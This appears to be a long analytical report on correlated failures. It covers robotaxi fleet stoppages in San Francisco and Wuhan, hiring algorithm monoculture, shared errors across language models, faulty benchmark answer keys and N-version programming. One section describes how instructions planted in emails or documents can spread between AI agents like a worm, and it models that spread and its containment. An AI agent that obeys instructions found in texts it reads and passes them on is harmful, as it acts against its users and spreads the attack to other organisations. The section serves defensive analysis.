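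The cars failed together because they had the same policy of asking when in doubt, the blackout gave many of them a reason to ask, and a limited group of people had to answer. Waymo did not disclose how many requests came in or how many people were answering, but an invented example shows how sharply a queue of requests can grow.

Suppose 900 cars share 30 helpers who each take a minute to answer a request, so together they can answer 30 a minute. On an ordinary day each car drives for an hour between requests, so about 15 requests arrive each minute and about 15 cars are waiting for an answer at any moment.

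In a blackout, each car drives for only 20 minutes between requests for help. If a helper were always free, about 43 of the 900 cars would be waiting at any moment. But 30 helpers can answer each car only once every half hour, so the queue grows until each car waits ten minutes for every 20 it drives. At that point 300 cars are standing still, which is twenty times the usual number even though the cars need help only three times as often.

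The order in which helpers answer requests also matters. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith, a scholar of automated driving law, speculates that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests could cause even longer delays than a shortage of helpers would. Smith noticed that some robotaxis in pictures from that day were blocking others. Answering a blocked car's request doesn't help until the car in front moves, so helpers may need to treat the cars as a group.

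A shared pool of helpers can also spread a regional problem to distant cities. If the 30 helpers also served cars in Los Angeles, those cars would wait in the same queue, even though their signals were working. Separate teams would prevent this, but then the Los Angeles team could not help San Francisco. An operator could get most of both benefits by lending out helpers while reserving a few for each city.

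San Francisco's emergency services became a backup for Waymo's helpers. At a hearing in March 2026, the head of the city's emergency management department said public safety officers were having to move robotaxis themselves, Gioino reports. These officers are a poor backup in a blackout, because the blackout also gives them plenty of other work.

Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when it had fewer cars, and they had worked in smaller outages. A test with a few cars or a few dark signals would not have revealed the problem, much as OpenAI's 2024 trial on a small server cluster did not reveal a load that grew with cluster size. After the blackout, Waymo began sending all its cars an update with information about regional power cuts so they can cross dark junctions more decisively. This should reduce the number of requests, but it also means that more decisions at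 dark junctions depend on software that every car shares, with less human checking.

### The Apollo Go stoppage in Wuhan

On 31 March 2026, many cars from Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped in the middle of roads in Wuhan. Police received the first reports at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A traffic police officer said at least 100 cars had stopped, in a video cited in Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026).

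Nobody was hurt, though other vehicles ran into some of the stationary cars. One passenger's 20-minute trip took nearly two hours because the car stopped on an elevated ring road. The doors opened, but the passenger stayed inside because of the traffic. Wang (2026) reports in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* that repeated calls to customer service went unanswered. As in San Francisco, many people needed help at once from a service that could normally expect calls one at a time.

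As of late July, neither Baidu nor the government had published details of the cause, according to The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026). The police's preliminary finding was a "system malfunction", as translated in The Star's *Wuhan police* (2026). An automated message in the ring-road passenger's car cited a "network issue". A customer service representative claimed to know nothing of a widespread fault, according to City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*.

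The most common explanation is that the cars lost contact with Baidu's central computers and stopped as a precaution. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that a communication failure was more likely than a fault in the driving software. 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology news site, states that a lost connection triggered a rule that made each car stop where it was, but names no source. The explanation fits the message in the car and the number of cars that stopped at once, but it is still unconfirmed and does not explain what broke the connection.

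It is also unclear why only about 100 cars stopped when Baidu had hundreds in Wuhan. Perhaps the others were off the road at that hour, or didn't use the part of the network that failed. Knowing the reason would help show whether Baidu's systems within the city were separated in a way that limited the failure.

If the common explanation is right, Waymo's cars in San Francisco could reach their helpers but sent too many requests for help at once, while Baidu's cars in Wuhan could not reach the central system at all. In that case, more helpers would have made a difference only in San Francisco.

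In both cities, a precaution that is tolerable for one car became dangerous when many cars took it at once. A rescue crew can deal with one robotaxi stopped in its lane, but a hundred can block several main roads and keep crews from getting through. Smith has argued for years that the industry needs a minimum standard for the state in which an automated car may stop when it cannot continue.

凤凰网科技 reports that China completed a draft mandatory standard in June 2026 that requires a car to handle the situation safely with its own systems when its connection is unstable or remote help fails. A car that can reach the side of the road by itself doesn't need the shared connection to stop safely. But it still runs the same software as the rest of the fleet, so all the cars would share any fault in the software that performs this manoeuvre.

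### Whether Apollo Go kept running in other cities

Apollo Go was operating in more than 20 cities, but press and police reports of stalled cars on 31 March concern only Wuhan. The trigger was therefore probably local, such as a fault in the city's connection or in the part of the central system that served it. An update sent to the whole fleet would probably have stopped cars elsewhere too, unless Baidu had sent it to Wuhan first.

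The separation ended once people began to respond. 王 (2026) writes in *趴窝60天后，武汉人呼唤萝卜快跑* that Apollo Go suspended service in Wuhan and several other places to correct problems. By late June it was running normally again in Suzhou, Chongqing, Chengdu and Shenzhen, but not in Nanjing, Hefei, Ezhou or Jiaxing. The column is self-published and relies partly on what users saw in the app, so its list of cities may contain mistakes.

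Baidu's mileage figures fit that account. Apollo Go's cars had driven more than 330 million kilometres in total by May, and more than 350 million by 18 August, according to Baidu (2026). The total had passed 390 million by the end of October, according to 虎嗅网's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site. The cars covered about 20 million kilometres in three months and about 40 million in the next ten weeks. The totals are rounded and include test drives abroad, but they suggest the fleet kept running at a reduced pace and then recovered.

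Service took longer to resume in Wuhan. Apollo Go was back in three of the city's districts on 3 August, according to 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). But in November, 虎嗅网 reported that, according to local officials, the cars were doing road tests in one district to prepare for a phased return of commercial service. The two reports are hard to reconcile unless the August return was partial or temporary. By either account, the hours-long stoppage led to months of disruption.

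### The pause on permits for every company

The Chinese government's response also affected companies whose cars had not failed. In April, three agencies told cities with robotaxis to review their safety, and China stopped issuing new permits for highly automated cars, according to unnamed sources in The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026). Without new permits, no company could add cars to its fleet, start a new test project or enter another city. Reuters could not immediately verify the pause, according to its report *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage Bloomberg News reports*.

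Two rivals, Pony.ai and WeRide, said their services were running normally. Pony.ai named four cities where it was operating as usual and said its preparations for two more, Changsha and Hangzhou, were on schedule. Shares in both companies still fell around 2% on the day of the news, while Baidu's fell as much as 3.9%.

The pause lasted roughly three months. Some cities gradually resumed issuing permits after an industry-wide review ended in late June, and one of the first went to Momenta, another developer, for trials in Shenzhen. Pony.ai received its permits to test in Changsha only around the start of December (Monika, 2026, *Pony.ai secures autonomous vehicle testing permits in Changsha*). It is unclear how much of that wait was due to the pause, since companies need permits and local preparation anyway.

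Separate ownership therefore kept the rivals' existing cars on the road but did not protect their plans to expand. The existing cars mattered more to a passenger in Shenzhen, who could still hail one from Pony.ai, but the harm to expansion plans was serious for a company that had to grow before it could make a profit.

The regulators may have had a good technical reason to include every company in the pause. Baidu had not published the cause, so outsiders could not rule out that other companies' cars would also stop in traffic if they lost their connection. If they would, the pause addressed a fault the companies shared. But a shared regulator can affect all the companies even when they have no fault in common. An earlier freeze on permits, in late 2024, followed protests in Wuhan about taxi drivers' jobs, not a technical failure.

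Operating in another country did more to shield Apollo Go's growth from the pause in China than separate ownership did to shield Pony.ai's. Baidu reports that Apollo Go launched a fully driverless commercial service in Dubai in the second quarter of 2026, while the pause was in force. Similarly, if an X-ray model missed a series of collapsed lungs and a health regulator suspended all such models, a hospital using another developer's sound model would have to stop, while a hospital abroad might keep using the faulty one.

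### Instructions that spread between AI agents

A trigger can also spread from one system to another on its own, without a control plane or a shared event. AI agents read emails, documents and messages, some of them from other agents, and may follow instructions in these texts as if their user had given them. If the instructions also lead an agent to pass the text on, the text can spread like a computer worm. If many agents run on the same few models, a text that works on one agent may work on many.

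Epidemiologists describe such spread with the reproduction number, R, which is the average number of new cases each case causes. For agents, R is the number of other agents each affected agent contacts, multiplied by the share of those that follow the instruction and pass it on.

Suppose each affected agent contacts 20 others and 10% of those pass the instruction on. R is then 2, and the number of new cases doubles with every round of messages. If one agent is affected at the start, 2,047 are affected after ten rounds. If a round takes a minute, this takes ten minutes, even if the agents are on five continents.

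If only 4% pass the instruction on, R is 0.8. On average, each round is then smaller than the last, and the outbreak reaches 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 agents in total. An imperfect defence is therefore enough if it brings R below 1. In this example, blocking 60% of the cases that would otherwise occur does that.

Operators have several ways to contain an outbreak:

- They can limit which agents may contact each other, which lowers the number of contacts and keeps an outbreak inside one group.
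- They can restrict what an agent may do because of a text it has read, or require a person's approval before it sends anything outside the organisation.
- They can delay messages. Holding each one for an hour leaves R at 2, but ten rounds then take more than ten hours, which gives people time to disconnect the affected agents.
- They can use different models. If four models are equally common, agents contact each other at random and the instruction works on only one model, R falls from 2 to 0.5.

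The benefit of using different models depends on which agents contact each other. If each organisation uses one model and its agents mostly write to each other, R stays close to 2 inside an organisation with the vulnerable model. All of that organisation's agents could pass the instruction on while the other organisations are barely affected.

These defences also make agents less useful, since people connect agents so they can exchange information quickly. A hospital might accept an hour's delay on messages about stationery orders but not on messages about collapsed lungs. It could keep the urgent messages fast but limit them to a patient number and a flag, with no free text that an agent could treat as an instruction.

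A single trial without a large outbreak is weak evidence that a network is safe. Even with R at 2, chance would end about 18% of outbreaks that start from a single agent, mostly within the first few rounds. Larger outbreaks can also stop well before they reach the whole network, as the Storm worm did. But an operator who sees an outbreak growing cannot count on it stopping by itself, and when each round takes a minute, a way to disconnect the agents has to be in place beforehand.

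## Separate organisations and separately trained models

If ten independent hospitals license an X-ray model from one vendor, anyone can find the dependence in their contracts. Models licensed from ten different developers may still share mistakes learned in training, which won't appear in any contract. The best evidence about shared vendors comes from hiring, while most of the evidence about different developers' models comes from standard test questions.

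### Many employers and one vendor

Hiring may already be close to an algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 60% of the Fortune 100 used algorithms from a single vendor, HireVue, as of May 2023. The paper studies another vendor, pymetrics, whose records link each person's applications across employers. The data cover 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022.

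The screening worked like this:

1. An applicant played 12 or 16 short online games that measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. Twelve of the games were the same for every position.
2. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to tell the play of at least 50 current employees in the role from the play of random people in its database.
3. The model gave the applicant a score between 0 and 1. A score below 0.5 meant "do not recommend", which happened to 41.8% of applications on average.
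4. The employer made the decision, but usually rejected people whom the model did not recommend without anyone looking at them.

Most employers had their own models, but they shared a vendor, a training method and a set of games. Pymetrics also reused an applicant's game results for 330 days, so one poor performance could count against them at every employer during that time. Forty-two models served more than one employer, and the few people who applied to two employers with the same model got the same score twice.

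Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendation, as did 4% of those who applied to ten. Bommasani and colleagues compared these figures with chance by estimating how often the same positions would all reject their applicants if each had judged a different, randomly chosen person. The observed rate was higher for every number of applications. As a rough guide, if every position independently rejected 41.8% of applicants, someone applying to four positions would have about a 3% chance of being rejected by all of them, and someone applying to ten would have about a one in 6,000 chance. Only 522 people applied to exactly ten positions, so the 4% figure represents about 21 people.

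More rejection than chance predicts does not necessarily mean more error, because some applicants are less suited to the jobs they apply for, and independent employers would also agree about many of them. Bommasani and colleagues had no separate measure of applicants' quality, so they could not tell how much of the agreement was justified.

Bommasani and colleagues compare the pymetrics results with an earlier experiment, in which economists sent 83,000 invented résumés to 108 large American firms. In that experiment, the share of applicants whom every firm rejected was close to what chance would predict. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the excess at pymetrics may therefore be specific to centralised screening. The contrast is weaker evidence for this than it appears, because the economists designed their résumés to be equally appealing, which left few weak candidates for every firm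 to reject.

In a simulation, the company scored 939 of its past applicants with 495 of its models, and every applicant received at least 52 recommendations. Bommasani and colleagues then supposed that people applied to a random selection of jobs similar to those they had really applied for. Applicants would have needed 25 applications to bring their chance of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models had been independent.

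A vendor's overall figures can also hide failures that affect one group. Across all positions, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a gap small enough to pass the usual test in American employment law. But 10.6% of individual positions failed that test for Black applicants, and those positions received about a quarter of Black applicants' applications.

### How a shared algorithm can lower everyone's results

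Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that a shared algorithm can do harm under normal conditions, even if it is more accurate than what it replaces. Warnings about monoculture usually concern a shock instead, such as a change in the economy that makes everyone's algorithm wrong at once.

In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool, and each candidate is worth the same to both. A firm can rank the candidates itself or use an algorithm's ranking. The firms' own rankings are independent of each other, while the algorithm gives both firms the same list. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available on its list. If both use the algorithm, the second firm gets the algorithm's second-ranked candidate, so one mistake in the list can hurt both. If they rank the candidates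 themselves, the second firm chooses from a ranking made independently of the first firm's.

The result needs two conditions:

- When two independent and equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate on either list is better, on average, than the second candidate on that list. This makes an independent opinion worth having for the firm that chooses second.
- The firm that chooses second does better, on average, if its rival used a less accurate ranking, because the rival is more likely to leave a good candidate behind.

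If both conditions hold, then no matter how accurate the firms' own rankings are, there is some more accurate algorithm that each firm would prefer to use regardless of what the other does. Yet both firms would do better if neither used it.

Suppose two hospitals each want to hire one of three radiologists, who are worth 2, 1 and 0 to either hospital. Under a standard model of random ranking errors, a hospital's own panel might rank the best radiologist first 57% of the time, and a shared algorithm 60% of the time. Each hospital gains by switching. But when both switch, the chance that neither hires the best radiologist rises from 11.6% to 12.7%, and the total value of the people they hire falls by about half a percent.

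That is a small loss, and there is a limit to how large it can get. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026; Jon Kleinberg co-wrote the 2021 paper) extended the model to any number of firms and sources of advice. It proved that when each firm chooses its advice selfishly, the total value is at least half of the most the firms could achieve together. The proof assumes, roughly, that every source is at least as likely to put any two candidates in the right order as in the wrong one. Without that assumption, the loss has no limit. An algorithm violates the assumption if it consistently ranks one kind of good candidate too low, or has any other consistent blind spot.

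The argument applies where one organisation's choice reduces the options left for another, as in hiring. It has little bearing on reading X-rays, because a correct reading at one hospital does not reduce the number of correct readings another can make.

### When models from different developers are wrong together

Kim and colleagues, whose comparison of 71 models came up earlier, also studied 349 models, most of them openly available. On 12,032 questions, most with ten possible answers, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time. Random choice among the wrong answers would give 13%.

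Using models from different companies reduced shared errors by less than a buyer might expect. In the larger set, models from the same company agreed on wrong answers 6.6 percentage points more often, and models with the same basic architecture 7.6 points more often, after allowing for other differences. More accurate models also shared more of their wrong answers, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no stated connection between them.

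Models that make the same mistakes are less useful for checking each other. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, the less accurate models scored too high because some of their wrong answers matched the grader's. A hospital that checks its X-ray model against another developer's would miss errors where both models misread an X-ray in the same way.

They also simulated a job market with up to 20 firms, in which each firm screened résumés with a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if every firm had chosen applicants at random. This exclusion rate measures how much the models agree, whether or not they pick the right people. The firms all had the same job description, so if their models had been perfect, all 20 would have interviewed the same quarter of applicants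 and excluded the other 75%.

Older commercial systems showed a similar pattern. Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023) describes a study of systems for recognising images, text and speech, sold between 2020 and 2022 by companies including Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft. In every setting, the systems all failed or all succeeded more often than expected by chance. When one system improved, it mainly helped people whom the others already served well. In a set of 656 photographs of skin lesions, three models gave the same result unusually often for darker skin, while two dermatologists showed no such difference between skin tones. Of these results, the skin lesion finding is the closest to the hospital example.

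#### Forecasts from three developers

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, from three different developers, for the probability of each of 568 events. Each model's error was its forecast minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). The errors of any two models had a correlation between 0.74 and 0.82, and Spiro concludes that the three were in effect a single noisy forecaster.

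The events had already been decided by 2025, so the models might have learned some of the outcomes in training. Spiro flagged 27% of the questions as probable leaks because all three models were right and nearly certain. Without those questions, the average correlation was 0.78, almost the same as before. The check would miss a question whose answer had leaked to only one or two of the models.

A bigger problem is that both errors are measured against the same outcome. Suppose two forecasters pick numbers around 50% at random, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and half the events happen. Their forecasts are unrelated to each other and to the outcomes, yet their errors have a correlation of 0.86, because both forecasts tend to be far too low when an event happens and far too high when it doesn't. A correlation of 0.77 is therefore weak evidence that the models work in similar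 ways. Stronger evidence is that all three overestimated the chance that an event would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

Fortuna and Bertalanič avoided this problem by asking estimation questions whose true answers were fixed numbers. Errors of different models had a correlation of 0.59, well below the 0.91 for copies of one model. By the effective-number formula, 30 different models were still equivalent to only 1.65 independent ones.

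### Questions that every model gets wrong

Pairwise figures cannot show how often all the models in a group fail together, so Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, counted the questions that every model got wrong. The largest test used 67 models from 21 providers.

| Task | Models | Questions | Every model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, competition mathematics | 67 | 330 | 17 (5.2%) |
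| MATH-Hard, more difficult problems | 67 | 298 | 13 (4.4%) |
| Competitive programming | 18 | 63 | 5 (7.9%) |
| GPQA-Diamond, graduate science, multiple choice | 52 | 130 | 0 |
| GPQA-Diamond, answers in the model's own words | 18 | 79 | 10 (12.7%) |

On MATH-500, a standard statistical model that used the correlation between every pair of AI models predicted an all-fail rate of 2.3%, less than half the observed 5.2%. There were only 17 all-fail questions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3.0% to 8.1%. The prediction matched the observed rate for pairs of models, but the gap grew steadily as Chen added more. The shared-cause formula predicts this pattern if there are a few questions that every model gets wrong.

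Weak models in the pool cannot explain the result, because each extra model adds another chance of a correct answer. The choice of models may still have raised the rate, since Chen left out versions built to reason at length, which would probably have solved some of the 17.

The science questions show how much the form of a test matters. If 18 models guessed independently among four options, all of them would be wrong only about 0.6% of the time, so a multiple-choice test can hide ignorance that every model shares. When the same questions were asked without options, there were ten that every model failed. Chen used a panel of five language models to grade the answers, and the share of questions that every model failed depends on how many graders must approve an answer. It ranges from 3.8% if one is enough to 24.1% if all five must approve.

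Having different developers again made only a modest difference. In a smaller test with 15 models, the average correlation on a mixed set of questions was 0.53 between models from the same developer and 0.46 between models from different developers. On a harder set, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38. Fortuna and Bertalanič found no clear difference between families of models, while Hossain and colleagues found a difference that changed with the set of questions.

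Different models still solved many questions that others got wrong. The best single model solved 83.6% of the MATH-500 questions, and 94.8% were solved by at least one model, so the other models solved about two-thirds of the questions the best one missed. But it is hard to know which model to believe. On a different set of questions, Chen tried four automatic ways of choosing a model for each question, and none did noticeably better than always using the best one.

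### Wrong answer keys and faulty grading

If a test's answer key is wrong, the grader will fail every model that solves the problem correctly, which looks exactly like a failure of the whole group. *ASyMOB*, a mathematics benchmark from 2025, cites error rates of up to 5–10% in existing mathematics tests, which is as high as the all-fail rate Chen measured. In one question in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025), Jake brings 6 balloons to a park and buys 3 more there. The question asks how many he brought, but the key gives 9 instead of 6. *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes a problem from MATH, the collection behind MATH-500. The written solution gives 6, but the software that prepared the key picked up a 12 from elsewhere in the solution.

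Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, treat models' unanimous disagreement with a benchmark's answer key as a warning that the key is wrong. Using 114 models and seven benchmarks, they looked for questions on which stronger models were more likely than weaker ones to disagree with the key. An AI model checked the 200 most suspicious questions and judged the key wrong on 95% of them. Some errors had carried over unchanged from older benchmarks into newer ones.

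A physics audit gives even more reason for doubt. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists reviewed questions that GPT-5.6-Sol, a leading model, had failed at every attempt. In three tests built from public exercises, 148 of the 152 apparent failures came from bad answer keys, unclear questions or faulty grading, and only four were the model's own mistakes. The audit covered one model in a different subject, so the proportion may not carry over to Chen's 17 questions.

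It would not have to carry over in full. The predicted rate of 2.3% is seven to eight of the 330 questions, so if nine or ten of the 17 had wrong answer keys, the observed rate would fall to the prediction. Correcting the keys would also lower the correlations between pairs, which would lower the predicted rate too, so a smaller excess might remain. Chen replaced a grading program that had misjudged long-winded models, in one case by 26 percentage points, but this would not correct any wrong answer keys.

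The programming test is less exposed to this issue. Chen kept a problem only if an accepted human solution passed the tests used on the models' programs, which eliminated 77 of 140. All 18 models still failed on five of the remaining 63, which is a very small number, but those five were known to be solvable.

Wrong answer keys also explain little of the broader correlation that Fortuna and Bertalanič found. Their audit flagged 5.5% of questions, and removing those changed the models' average shared error by only about 5%. Wrong keys matter most when researchers count the few questions that every model fails, because they are concentrated among those questions.

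### Why separately trained models make the same mistakes

Overlapping training text is the most obvious cause of shared errors. Developers collect much of it from the same public web, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) notes that large collections of text contain many factual errors, which models may reproduce. Later training removes some of these errors, such as common misconceptions. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) found that models from four developers misdescribed writing systems in similar ways, and attributes this to shared web text. That is plausible, but the developers also use similar methods. Separating the two explanations would require training models that differ only in their text.

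The effect of similar methods is equally hard to isolate. In Kim and colleagues' data, the effect of a shared architecture may partly reflect shared ancestry, since many open models are adapted from a few originals. The cleanest evidence comes from Hossain and colleagues, who compared two judges that differed only in the random numbers used in training. Because the judges shared everything else, the comparison cannot show which shared factors made their errors alike.

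Developers can also train a new model on answers written by an existing one. The new model may learn the old one's mistakes, and two companies' products can become alike without any visible link between them. None of these studies isolates that effect, and outsiders rarely know enough to try. For example, the researchers in Stanford HAI's account said they knew nothing about the training data behind the commercial systems they compared.

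Some agreement between models comes from the test's format. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for groups of questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together. Apart from overall skill, the strongest pattern was a preference for certain answer letters, and it depended largely on one small model.

Finally, separately trained models may fail on the same question because it is hard. If ten models miss a collapsed lung in a badly exposed X-ray, they need not share a fault, because a good radiologist might miss it too.

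### Whether the agreement is excessive

Whether models agree too much depends on how much agreement to expect from independent models. Eckhardt and Lee's mathematics implies that this baseline will be too low if it ignores how hard each question is, because even unrelated models fail together on hard questions.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, make this objection to much of the research on shared errors. The objection comes from within the field, since Garg worked on Kim and colleagues' study and Raghavan co-wrote the 2021 hiring model. The paper re-examines both of Kim and colleagues' sets of test results with a baseline that includes the difficulty of each possible answer as well as each model's ability. For the smaller set, most of the excess agreement shrank sharply, and some of it turned slightly negative.

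That could mean that the models are independent once difficulty is taken into account, or that the baseline has hidden the problem, because difficulty could be estimated only from the models' own results. If every model shares a blind spot, the questions in it will look difficult. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, which presumably have a lot in common, they found almost no excess agreement. It emerged as they added other companies' models for comparison. They also proved that a flexible enough baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement.

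Jo and colleagues could not decide between the two explanations for the smaller set. In the larger set, the models formed two clusters that seemed to follow developer and model family, and did not follow accuracy or subject. Jo and colleagues conclude that the larger set contains some monoculture.

One possible response is to build a separate baseline for each question. For each pair of models, *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses all the other models to estimate how often two wrong answers to that question would match. This accounts for questions that have an especially plausible wrong answer, but it would still miss a fault that all the models share.

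The objection applies fully to the excess rejections at pymetrics, where the baseline ignored differences between applicants, and to the 60% agreement in Kim and colleagues' smaller set. It does not apply to the 42 models that pymetrics used for several employers, because those gave identical scores by construction. Chen's excess on MATH-500 shows that failures are concentrated on certain questions, but hard questions would produce that pattern as readily as a flaw in training.

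The count of questions that every model failed needs no baseline. If a hospital's main and backup models both misread an image, the backup doesn't help, whatever the cause. But the cause does affect what the hospital should do next. If the images are too poor to read, it should buy a better X-ray machine, since another developer's model would fail on them too. If the models have all learned the same mistake, a model trained on different images might catch it.

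### From test questions to catastrophic failures

An all-fail rate of 5.2% in competition mathematics is not an estimate of how often ten hospitals' models will all fail on X-rays. Test designers choose questions hard enough to separate good models from bad ones, while most hospital images are routine. The models in a test also all receive the same question, whereas ten hospitals read different images unless the same trigger reaches all of them.

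A wrong answer in a test has no consequences outside the test. A shared error can become a catastrophe only if many organisations act on it before anyone notices and the damage is hard to reverse. The pymetrics data are closer to real harm, since applicants may have missed out on jobs because of their scores. But any harm was spread over four years and reached one applicant at a time. It was therefore less dramatic than an outage, and also easier to miss, because no single employer could see that the others had rejected the same person.

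Test results could also understate the danger, because the tests mostly measure what models don't know or can't work out. They include few of the inputs that an attacker would design to deceive several models at once, and they don't cover the cloud services and software libraries that different developers' models may share.

The tests are also far too small to detect rare shared failures. Even if the 67 models had never all failed on the same question, a test of 330 questions would have shown only that the rate at which they all fail was probably below 0.9%. To show with the same confidence that several models all fail on fewer than one X-ray in a million, a hospital network would need about three million X-rays, each with a reliable diagnosis, and no shared failures among them.

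## Building different versions on purpose

Models from different developers share many of their mistakes, but nobody designed those models to fail differently. Engineers can try to design for this by having several teams build the same system without communicating, or by requiring each team to use a different method. Researchers have studied both approaches with ordinary software for decades, and in 2026 they repeated the best-known experiment with AI coding agents.

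### Letting separate programs vote

N-version programming means running several separately written versions of a program side by side and letting them vote on the output. N stands for the number of versions. It works like this:

1. Somebody writes a specification, which says what the program must do.
2. N teams each write a program to that specification without talking to each other.
3. All N programs receive every input.
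4. A small separate program, the voter, compares the outputs and passes on the majority's answer.

Suppose each of three versions fails on one input in 1,000. If they fail independently, at least two fail on the same input only about three times in a million, so a majority vote fails less than 1/300 as often as a single version.

Some early systems ran two versions of a program and responded safely when the versions disagreed. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) gives two examples. On the Airbus A310, two programs on different processors controlled the slats and flaps, the parts of the wing that add lift at low speed. If their outputs differed too much, the system disconnected, and the crew could still land safely with backup procedures. On the railways around Gothenburg, signals turned red when two programs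 disagreed. Neither system would detect an error if both programs made the same mistake.

Supporters also hoped to save money on testing. Testers could run two versions on a huge number of inputs and count every agreement as a correct answer, instead of working out the right answers by hand. Each version could also be less reliable than a single program would have to be, and one writer suggested buying versions by mail order from hobbyists. All these savings depend on the versions failing independently.

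### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Knight and Leveson tested that assumption with 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. Each student wrote a program that decides from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students could consult any books but could not discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. It then ran on a million more, and Knight and Leveson counted a failure on each test where any of its 241 yes-or-no results differed from those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

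Six of the 27 programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, this would have happened on about 127 tests. On two of the tests, eight programs failed together.

The students were at two universities a continent apart, yet every shared fault in Knight and Leveson's preliminary analysis appeared at both. For example, the program had to determine whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot one of the two cases.

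Programs with the same fault did not always fail on the same tests. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. This fault caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of their programs, but it made two or more of the programs fail on the same test only eight times.

Knight and Leveson suggested that the programs shared mistakes because some parts of the problem were hard for everyone, or because testing removes unusual mistakes more readily than common ones. In the second case, the 200 tests that each program had to pass would have left mainly the mistakes that several students had made. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which they had improved after an earlier experiment exposed ambiguities.

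The experiment was controversial. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, the two researchers complained that some supporters of N-version programming had misdescribed their work. The experiment was limited in that most of the students had less than a year of programming experience outside their degrees, and the longest program had only 1,004 lines. More experience may not have helped much, though, since the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others.

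Knight and Leveson's published counts show that voting would have prevented most failures. A single version failed 702 times on average in the million tests. The average group of three, deciding by majority, would have failed 37 times, and a vote among all 27 versions would never have been wrong. If the versions had failed independently, the average group of three would have failed about once. Voting in groups of three would therefore have removed about 95% of failures, compared with the 99.8% that a designer would have expected from assuming independence.

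The difference matters most where a failure could kill people, because designers then need failure rates too low to measure. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming that versions fail independently at rates that low.

### Requiring different methods

Knight and Leveson's students were free to choose their own methods, and many chose similar ones. A project manager could instead require each team to use different methods. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* distinguishes between diversity that arises naturally from separate teams and diversity that a higher authority forces on them.

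Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, worked out what forced diversity could achieve. They extended Eckhardt and Lee's model, in which versions fail together more often than independent ones because some inputs are hard for all of them. Let a(x) be the probability that a version built by method A fails on input x, and b(x) the same for method B. The probability that one version of each kind fails is then:

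joint failure rate = average of a(x) × b(x) = (average of a) × (average of b) + covariance of a and b

The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easy for the other. If it is negative, the two versions fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. This can happen only when the methods differ, because with a single method the covariance becomes a variance, which cannot be negative.

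Suppose half of a hospital's chest X-rays show patients standing and half show patients lying down. Method A fails on 1% of the standing images and 3% of the lying-down images. The rates are reversed for method B, so each method fails on 2% of images overall.

| Pair of versions | Both fail, standing | Both fail, lying down | Both fail overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both built by method A | 0.01% | 0.09% | 0.05% |
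| One built by each method | 0.03% | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| Independent, with the same averages | 0.04% | 0.04% | 0.04% |

A mixed pair fails together no more often than the average of the two unmixed pairs, because if a and b are the two methods' failure rates on a given kind of image, a × b can never be greater than the average of a² and b². But a mixed pair can be worse than two versions built by the better method. If method A fails on 0.1% of every kind of image and method B on 5%, a mixed pair fails together 50 times as often as two versions built by method A. Making a team use a poor method for the sake of variety can therefore make joint failures more common.

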